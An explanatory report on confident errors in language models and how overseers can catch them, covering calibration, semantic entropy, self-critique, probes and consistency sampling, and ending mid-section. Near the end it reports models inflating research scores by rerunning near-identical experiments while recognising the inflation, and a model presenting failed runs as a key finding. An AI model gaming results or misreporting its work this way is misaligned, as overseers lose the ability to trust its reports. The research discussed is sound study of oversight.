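# Overseeing AI systems on the errors they are most confident about

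## What a confident error is and how confidence is measured

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. It differs from deliberate deception, in which the deceiver knows the right answer and hides it. Both people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make confident errors. These errors are a problem for oversight because most inexpensive ways of catching mistakes depend on someone or something expressing doubt. A doctor orders another test when unsure of a diagnosis, and a company running an AI system sends the system's low-confidence answers to a human. Neither check catches an error made with full confidence. Medicine has studied the problem in doctors for decades and has tried remedies such as second readers and checklists, while the research on AI systems is much younger.

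Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. DeepSeek's chatbot began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. All three were wrong (one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none of the chatbots said it did not know.

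In an invented but ordinary medical case, a man comes to an emergency department with severe chest pain. The doctor has seen hundreds of heart attacks, concludes that this is another and orders blood thinners. But the wall of the man's aorta has torn, which can cause much the same pain and which blood thinners can make worse. A scan would show the tear, but the doctor is sure of the diagnosis and sees no reason to order one.

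An *endorsed error* is a wrong answer that its author still affirms when asked to check it. Neither example yet qualifies, because DeepSeek's chatbot might have withdrawn its answer if asked to check, and the doctor might have thought of the aorta. Confidence when answering probably correlates with persistence under questioning, but they are different measurements, and a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

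### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure is *stated confidence*, in which whoever gives the answer also gives a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". It is the only one of the three measures that works equally well for doctors and machines, but it has a poor reputation for language models. In *HACK*, a study of certainty in model errors, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) do not use self-reports because they consider them often unreliable.

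*Token probability* is the probability a language model computes internally, at each step of its writing, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Simhi and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token, so a model that begins its answer with "Pacific" at a probability of 0.95 counts as highly certain. They also use the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, which shows whether the second was nearly as probable as the first. Both measures partly reflect wording. If a model is sure the answer is the Pacific but could equally well begin with "The" or "Pacific", it will score as uncertain.

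*Agreement across samples* avoids some of that trouble. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Each answer looked precise, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing.

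*Semantic entropy* turns such scatter into a number. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "1 January" and "New Year's Day" count as one answer, and then averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability:

SE ≈ −(1/C) × Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

Here C is the number of groups and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of group i given the question x. If every sample means the same thing, the score is 0. If the samples give three equally likely dates, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

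Agreement between samples is also an imperfect measure, because samples can agree on a wrong answer. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but the model returned 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials, so two samples could easily match and both be wrong.

### How errors get past a threshold

A confidence score is useful for oversight only if it separates wrong answers from right ones. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast matches the average frequency of rain. A much stricter one is that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other value.

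The difference matters when someone uses confidence to decide what to review. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The table shows two invented ways those errors could be distributed. In both, average confidence and accuracy are 90%.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong, if calibrated in every row | Wrong, if calibrated only on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 40 |
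| 90% | 300 | 30 | 35 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Now suppose a perfect reviewer checks every answer below 85% confidence and accepts the rest unchecked. If every row is calibrated, the reviewer reads 200 answers and finds 60 errors. The other 140 are *false alarms*, right answers that the threshold sent to review. The remaining 40 errors are *misses*, which go unchecked because they are above the threshold. Misses occur even with perfect calibration because small error rates add up over the 800 answers in the upper rows. At 98% confidence, for example, 10 errors in 500 answers are expected. Raising the threshold to 95% cuts the misses to 10, but the reviewer then has to read half of all the answers, including 410 false alarms.

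When a system is calibrated only on average, the same 85% threshold catches 25 errors and misses 75. The system is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low. These faults cancel in the average, so the two systems look identical if only the average is checked.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary of how well a signal ranks errors. It is the chance that the signal makes a randomly chosen wrong answer look more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The system calibrated in every row scores 0.80 and the other scores 0.56, so the AUROC reflects a difference that average calibration doesn't show. But even with a respectable score of 0.80, the first system lets 40 of its 100 errors through. To know how many confident errors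 a check catches, one has to count them at the threshold in use.

Even the choice of threshold can hide confident errors. Simhi and colleagues choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest answers, counting wrong answers above it and right answers below it. In the invented example, the 85% threshold misclassifies 40 wrong answers and 140 right ones, 180 in all. Flagging nothing misclassifies only the 100 wrong answers. Under this rule, reviewing nothing would be better, because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they kept the natural ratio of right to wrong answers, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as certain, so they switched to equal numbers of each.

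### Certainty and knowledge

A model can get a fact wrong because it never learned it, or despite producing it correctly on other occasions. Simhi and colleagues divide each of these cases by whether the model's certainty is high or low, which gives four kinds of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the right knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

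The labels take some getting used to, since an "uninformed guess" here is a wrong answer that the model gives with high certainty.

To sort errors this way, the researchers first had to determine what each model knew. They asked three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) trivia questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up fewer than 6% of the total. Then they took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and changed the wording around them, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models now answered roughly 4% to 14% of these questions incorrectly. For example, Llama had answered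 that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

Six right answers out of six are reasonable evidence that a model knows a fact, but a model that gives six wrong answers may still hold the fact and rarely retrieve it. The researchers therefore tried a second test, *activation steering*. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on right answers and on wrong ones, then added that difference to its activity as it answered. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help only when the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors in the "has the knowledge" group and 5% to 7% in the other. This gap supports the classification but also shows that it is imprecise, since steering failed to correct most errors in the first group and corrected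 a few in the second.

The classification affects what a check could achieve. If the model contains the right answer, asking a different question or examining the model's internal state might bring it out. If the model never contained the answer, the correction has to come from outside, from a document, another model or a person. High certainty occurs in both groups. Of the errors on questions the models could answer, between 9% and 43% were high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

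### Why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, offer the best-known explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They start from an easier task: given a response, decide whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, by accepting the responses to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. Mistakes in the easier task then set a floor under mistakes in writing answers:

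error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid responses and E is the set of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small. A person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't distinguish it from the other dates, so the misclassification rate approaches one half and the lower bound on the error rate approaches 100%. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, since these appear constantly in the training text.

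That explains why models make errors but not why they state them confidently. A pretrained model that doesn't know someone's birthday should spread its probability over many dates, and later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". The second part of the argument explains why this often doesn't happen. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. If two models have identical knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so, according to the argument, they end up favoring models that guess confidently.

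Two real models come close to this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of those answers wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L): 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 90% for 9. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question, so stating the penalty did not by itself eliminate the overconfidence.

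In the same experiment, each model also went through a simple check in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no stated penalty, the scores imply that the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%. The researchers used default settings and warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison between models. About a third of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude's got through the check, mostly because the model had given compatible wrong answers both times.

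The mathematics of the grading argument is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from benchmark scoring, because the experiment shows what the scores reward, not how any developer trained a model. Simhi and colleagues found one piece of evidence that later training matters. About 20% of errors had a token probability of 0.5 or higher in the base version of Mistral, while about 20% had 0.9 or higher in the version trained to follow instructions.

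The argument is also limited mainly to errors made under uncertainty. A student who bluffs in an exam knows the answer may be wrong, and a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts is in a similar position. Penalties and repeated sampling can expose that kind of error, but they are likely to help much less with a wrong answer that the model would repeat every time.

### How often current models guess

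*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have abstained. It consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models have much lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

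A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's own results page, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answered about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and did not answer most of the rest.

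These figures measure guessing but not how certain the model was. A wrong answer that the model would have rated at 30% counts the same as one it would have rated at 99%. A low rate is good for users, but it does not make the remaining errors easy to find. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure avoids its doubtful mistakes, so the 5% that Gemini 4 Carbon still got wrong may well include a larger share of confident errors.

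## A model asked to check its own answers

One way to look for errors in a model's answers is to show the model each answer and ask whether it is correct. This self-critique needs no second model, reference work or human reviewer. Any wrong answer that the model affirms is an endorsed error. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, counted such errors. They gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google.

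In the test, the model first gave a short answer, without any reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received the question and its answer in a separate prompt, with instructions to reply with a single letter, Y if the answer was correct and N if not. Finally, the model saw its verdict and answered the question again. It always chose the most probable next token, so a changed answer could not come from random sampling.

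Gemma affirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A count elsewhere in the paper, 540 errors flagged out of 1,764, puts the second figure nearer 69%. In approximate numbers:

| First answer | Affirmed | Doubted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,350 | 110 | 5,460 |
| Wrong | 1,220 | 540 | 1,760 |
| Total | 6,570 | 650 | 7,220 |

A "no" from the model was informative, since about five in six of the answers it doubted were wrong. A "yes" was much less informative, because about 81% of the affirmed answers were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers. Accepting every affirmed answer would have meant accepting about 1,220 errors.

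The endorsed errors also tended to be the confident ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one endorsed error and one flagged error, the endorsed error had the higher stated confidence 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the analysis. So the check worked best on errors that the model had already rated as less certain, and a confidence threshold would have sent some of those to review anyway.

Part of the problem is that Gemma answered "yes" too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates two measures. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the verdicts distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence of error it takes to produce a "no". Gemma's d′ was a respectable 1.67, where 0 means no discrimination, but its criterion heavily favoured "yes".

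The model gives a probability to each letter, so an operator could change the criterion by requiring a stronger "yes". Under the bell curves that d′ assumes, a balanced criterion would catch about 80% of the errors (roughly 1,400) and doubt about 20% of the right answers (roughly 1,100). The model would still endorse roughly 350 errors, the ones it affirmed most strongly. These figures are extrapolated from a single measured point, and the real trade-off may be worse.

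### What the second answers added

Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second, a net gain of about 270 questions. The published significance test implies that roughly 300 wrong answers became right and 40 right answers became wrong. Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had doubted, but only about a third of the wrong answers it changed became right. About 1,500 final answers were wrong.

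It is not clear that checking produced the gain. The first prompt forbade reasoning but the last one did not, and the second answers often contained reasoning or hedging, so some of the improvement may come from being allowed to reason. The study cannot separate the two effects because it has no group of questions that the model answered again at the same length without judging its first answer.

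Gemma also changed 27% of the errors it had just affirmed, about 330 answers. A better check than the verdict alone may be to ask for a new answer as well, and treat either a "no" or a changed answer as a warning. That would have flagged about 870 errors, roughly half of the total, instead of 540, but missed around 900 that Gemma affirmed and then repeated. It would probably add few false alarms. In a repeat of the experiment on 3,500 questions with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, the same rule would have caught about 127 more errors and flagged only 13 more right answers.

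False alarms were much more common on a different task. Kumaran and colleagues also used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. On the 3,395 "neutral" cases, Gemma answered "no" when checking 66% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones. Each group contained about 910 answers, so a "no" was about as likely to be a false alarm as to identify a real error. The second round corrected about 590 wrong answers and made about 370 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 59.4% to 66.1%. On the other two labels, Gemma affirmed nearly all its answers, including most of some 1,400 errors.

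Stated confidence was misleading on the neutral cases. It averaged 0.61 for the errors that Gemma endorsed and 0.57 for the right answers it endorsed.

### First-order and second-order confidence

To explain why a model might reject an answer it has just chosen as the most probable, Kumaran and colleagues draw on work by the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (Daw is also a co-author of the paper). In a *first-order* system, a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a *second-order* system, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that is at least partly independent of the process that produced the answer.

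Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. If it answers "Sydney" and then checks that answer against the same probabilities, Sydney still comes first. The model can see how large the lead is, but it has no grounds for preferring a different answer.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error. This is true when there are only two options, because the chosen one always has a probability of at least 50%. With many options, the leading answer might have a probability of only 20%, and a first-order system could then work out that its answer is probably wrong, though it still could not name a better one.

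The paper's analogy for the second-order kind is the difference between recall and recognition. Someone trying to recall an actor's name may blurt out the wrong one and recognise at once that it is wrong, even though they still can't recall the right one. A language model could do something similar, because it can process the question and the whole answer together once the answer is complete.

The data support some separation of this kind. If Gemma's verdicts came from the same signal as its answers, the answers' token probabilities should predict which errors it would flag. Among wrong answers, they predicted this no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Stated confidence was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74.

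Answering and checking can share mistakes even when they are partly independent, because both rely on what the same network learned in training. If training left the model with a firm but false association between Australia's capital and Sydney, it will also judge "Sydney" to be correct when it checks the answer. One would expect self-critique to help mainly with errors that Simhi and colleagues class as occurring despite the model having the right knowledge, and much less where the knowledge is missing or false.

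### A verdict formed before the question

In the checking prompt, the model's answer comes first, then a line break, then the instruction to verify. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on this state, about halfway through the model's 62 layers, to predict whether Gemma would output Y or N.

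The probe's AUROC was 0.986 over all answers and 0.958 over wrong answers alone, where the best combination of token probability and stated confidence reached 0.715. The model's verdict on its own answer was therefore largely determined before it was asked to check.

A further experiment tested whether the model uses this state. The researchers overwrote the answer in the prompt with averaged values, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring only the original state at the line break raised d′ to 0.89. Erasing only that state made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

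The researchers trained the probe to predict the model's verdict, so its AUROC of 0.986 measures how well it does that, not how well it finds errors. The verdict is wrong about most errors, and a probe that predicted every verdict correctly would flag the same 540 errors as the model and pass the same 1,220. The probe's score correlated 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The researchers didn't train any of the study's probes to separate right first answers from wrong ones, which is what finding endorsed errors would require.

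The paper interprets the result as evidence that the internal signal holds more information about the model's accuracy than the model's stated confidence does. The verdict predictions support a narrower claim, that the signal holds more information than stated confidence about what the model will say when asked to check its answer.

Two other results do provide information beyond the model's verdict. Among endorsed errors, a probe predicted which ones Gemma would change anyway, with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the model's outward signals. Some endorsed errors therefore come with detectable signs of doubt. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe also predicted whether the new one would be right. Its AUROC on trivia was only 0.614, though stated confidence was close to guessing at 0.524. On the neutral MNLI cases, the probe reached 0.862. This signal could help an operator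 decide whether to accept a revision, but it is available only after the model has changed its first answer.

### Wrong answers from another source

If a model is lenient towards its own work, one remedy would be to disguise the work as someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues ran a test that seems relevant. For 1,929 of the questions, they had GPT-4o write three wrong answers: a plausible one, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field. They also changed "Your answer" in the prompt to "The candidate's answer".

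Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors on these questions, compared with 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the gap. A figure caption attributes it to a bias towards self-generated answers, while the appendix attributes it to how hard each answer is to evaluate.

The second explanation is better supported, because the two groups of questions differ. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's wrong answers cover all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma had answered correctly. A model that would itself answer "Canberra" can easily reject "Sydney" from someone else.

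As a rough estimate, if Gemma got 25% of these questions wrong, as in the main experiment, and endorsed GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers to them as often as its own errors (59% of the time), that would account for about 15 of the 31 percentage points. The other 16 would follow if it endorsed 22% of the plausible wrong answers on questions it got right. The results are therefore compatible with no self-preference. A fair test would compare how often Gemma endorses its own wrong answers and GPT-4o's only on questions Gemma got wrong, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

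### The case for self-critique

Researchers have disagreed about self-correction for several years, partly because they have used the term for different procedures. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their results worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues separated settings that earlier papers had grouped together. The main division is between *intrinsic* self-correction, in which the model has only its own output to work with, and correction with outside help, such as the result of running code.

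Models seemed to have more trouble finding errors than correcting them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could fix mistakes in reasoning when shown where the mistakes were. Many self-critique procedures depend entirely on the model finding its own errors. In the one used by *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model answers, criticises the answer and then writes a new one, with an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors, so any error the critique misses stays in the new answer. Challenging the model regardless of what the critique found is no easy fix, since *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging models lowered their performance.

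Two self-checking methods have also improved results. In Self-Refine (2023), a model revises its output until the output passes the model's own check. SETS (2025) combines self-checking with several parallel attempts. Developers can also train models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two systems, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning or similar feedback to teach a model to do this over several turns.

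A model can score better after such training without getting better at finding its confident errors. Kumaran and colleagues point out that in one fine-tuning study, the model may have learned only to keep its high-confidence answers and change its low-confidence ones. Doing so can raise accuracy while leaving every confident error in place.

The best argument for self-critique is that it requires only one letter of output per answer. If a person then reviewed only the 650 answers that Gemma flagged, they would find 31% of the errors by reading 9% of the answers, whereas reading 9% at random would find about 9% of the errors. Self-critique is therefore a good way to decide what to read first, but it doesn't justify leaving the other 91% unread, because those answers contain 69% of the errors.

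Self-critique should also have to outperform other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues argue for comparing it with self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. The Gemma experiment does not include this comparison.

### Stronger models

Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and both answered without reasoning first. A more capable model might be a better checker, but its remaining errors might also be harder to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, cites a 2026 paper by Li which found that the second effect was stronger. Weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper and harder to correct.

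The two models in the DeepMind study only partly fit this pattern. Qwen, the weaker model, flagged about 50% of its errors, while Gemma flagged only 31%. But Qwen's revisions succeeded less often, so each model repaired roughly one error in six or seven.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often check and revise their work along the way. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to act on the same internal signal that the probe picked up in Gemma, though they did not test this. If so, the models have already used that signal to check their final answers, and asking "is this correct?" again would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

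According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output than less advanced ones, and were sometimes more biased.

The research group Epoch AI saw something similar when it gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Hong assessed the quality of the work and did not measure confidence, so the report does not show how often a frontier model affirms a factual error. It does suggest that self-review is unreliable on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key and are where people would most like to delegate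 the checking.

Some false claims in a model's work are not honest mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inflated their research results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

An error by GPT-6 Astra looks more like an honest one. Hong and colleagues report that Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues don't mention anyone asking Astra to check its work, so the error was confident, but we don't know whether Astra would have endorsed it on review. Checking only the calculations would probably have missed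 the error, because the mistake was in the set-up and in how Astra interpreted the failures.

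## Flagging answers by how confident the model is

Confidence-based flagging sends answers below a confidence threshold to review and lets the rest pass. It requires a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it doesn't require the model to judge its own work. The most convenient score is the model's stated confidence, which was useless for this purpose in a recent test of a widely used model.

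*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. Developers can see its answers but not its token probabilities, and apps typically show those answers to users without a human or larger model checking them first.

### Apple's on-device model

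The researchers gave the model about 2,900 factual questions and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 98.8, but only about 29% of its answers were right.

An overconfident model's scores can still help an operator flag errors if they are slightly lower for wrong answers, say 97% instead of 99%. The AUROC would reflect this difference, since it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. But Apple's model had an AUROC of 0.47, so its wrong answers had, if anything, slightly higher confidence than its right ones. Three open models of similar size scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't unique to Apple's model.

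The researchers also looked for other signs of error that a user could see. They collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. For each answer they measured 15 features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Two classifiers trained on these features reached AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. The researchers call this equivalent to chance, but it is slightly better, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.525 to 0.571. Both figures are reliably below 0.60, the researchers' minimum for a useful filter. The features describe the form of an answer and not its content, so a user who knows the subject might still notice an implausible answer.

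Only consistency sampling worked reasonably well as a signal. The researchers asked the model the same question five times and treated disagreement among its answers as a warning. They compared this with several signals that need less compute, using TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The hedge-to-verify ratio in the table compares expressions of doubt in the model's reasoning with signs that it is checking its work.

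| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of response | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement across samples | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Answer length helped somewhat on the maths problems, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard. On trivia, none of the low-compute signals was much better than guessing.

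### What abstaining cost

A developer can ask the model the same question five times and withhold the answer if the responses don't agree closely enough. Pandey and colleagues chose the required level of agreement using one set of questions and tested this rule on others.

The first test of the rule used 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The right response is to decline or to point out the mistake. The model confidently made up answers to 57 of the questions (75%) without the rule, and to only 2 (3%) with it. Made-up answers probably vary more than remembered ones because the model has no stored fact to return to on each attempt.

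The rule was more costly on 103 ordinary factual questions. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Answer withheld | 20 | 54 | 74 |
| Total | 44 | 59 | 103 |

The rule caught 54 of the 59 errors, but it also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers. *Coverage*, the share of questions that still got an answer, fell to 28%. Withholding 74 answers at random would have caught about 42 errors and lost about 32 right answers. The rule beat chance, but it caught many of the errors only because it withheld most answers. That probably also explains part of its success on the false-premise questions.

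Accuracy among the answers shown rose from 43% to 83%. Five of the 29 answers were still wrong, and because the sample is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 36%. The audit measured stated confidence but did not include a step where the model checked its answers, so we don't know how many of the five errors it would have marked as correct.

Each question also takes five times as much computation, so a phone answers more slowly and its battery drains faster. The researchers suggest using the rule only for high-stakes questions.

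### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

Consistency sampling works when a model is unsure of its wrong answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gave confidently to questions it had shown it could answer. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK*, which came later, uses much of the same method.

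The researchers identified such errors in three steps:

1. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, as in *HACK*.
2. They asked those questions again after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
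3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer and kept those above a threshold.

The second step produced errors on roughly 2% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model, the question set and the introduction. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the child's introduction, it answered "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 0.98.

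For the third step, the researchers used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. To estimate semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers and used a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to group the ones that meant the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other.

The formula averages over the groups without weighting them by size, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one and can make a fairly confident model look uncertain. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the formula gives a score of about 1.2, which is higher than the 1.1 for three equally likely answers. Standard entropy, which weights each group by its probability, would give 0.33.

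As in *HACK*, the researchers set the threshold at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more certain.

Some of these "errors" may be correct answers. The paper prints six examples, one for each model, and the answer key looks doubtful in two of them. For a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area, the key gives "biodiversity", but the model answered "species richness", which is the standard term. For a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the key gives June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake.

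Six examples are too few to estimate how common this is. The researchers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because the answers looked too much like correct ones, and a check in *HACK* found one misclassified example in 40. But in any count of confident errors on a public benchmark, faults in the answer key should be concentrated among the high-certainty cases, since a model is more likely to be certain when it is right.

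### Testing whether the errors are noise

High-certainty errors may only reflect random variation in certainty, in which case changing the introduction would change which errors score high. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing the high-certainty errors from the child's introduction with those from the Alice and Bob story. They used *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

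For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the similarity was 27%. Random sets of the same number of errors had a similarity of about 4%. If each set contained 100 questions, the sets of certain errors would share about 43 questions and the random sets about 7. The overlap was greater than chance for every model and certainty measure, so the certain errors are not just noise.

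But the *least* certain errors also overlapped in the same test, with a similarity of 18%, equivalent to about 30 shared questions out of 100. Much of the overlap beyond chance therefore arises because a model's certainty about a given question is fairly stable, whether high or low. The paper's final version describes high-certainty errors as fundamentally distinct from others, but the overlap test is only weak evidence for that. High-certainty errors could equally be the upper end of a continuous range.

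The first version of the paper tested three ways of having a model abstain when its certainty is low, and all of them missed a significant share of the errors. In the final version, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Simhi and colleagues report that existing methods do worse on confident errors than on errors in general, and that a probe-based method does better.

This result is partly due to the researchers selecting errors for high certainty, which meant that a filter that flags low-certainty answers was bound to miss many of them. The comparison in *HACK* is more informative because it includes methods that don't use a certainty score. Simhi and colleagues found that prompting methods, one of which asked the model to reflect on its answer, caught the smallest share of high-certainty errors, certainty-based methods caught more, and probes caught the most. A probe trained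 on extra examples of these errors beat the existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

### Errors that repeat every time

Consistency sampling cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives on every attempt. If the model has a fixed probability of giving a particular wrong answer, the chance that all the samples agree on it is easy to calculate:

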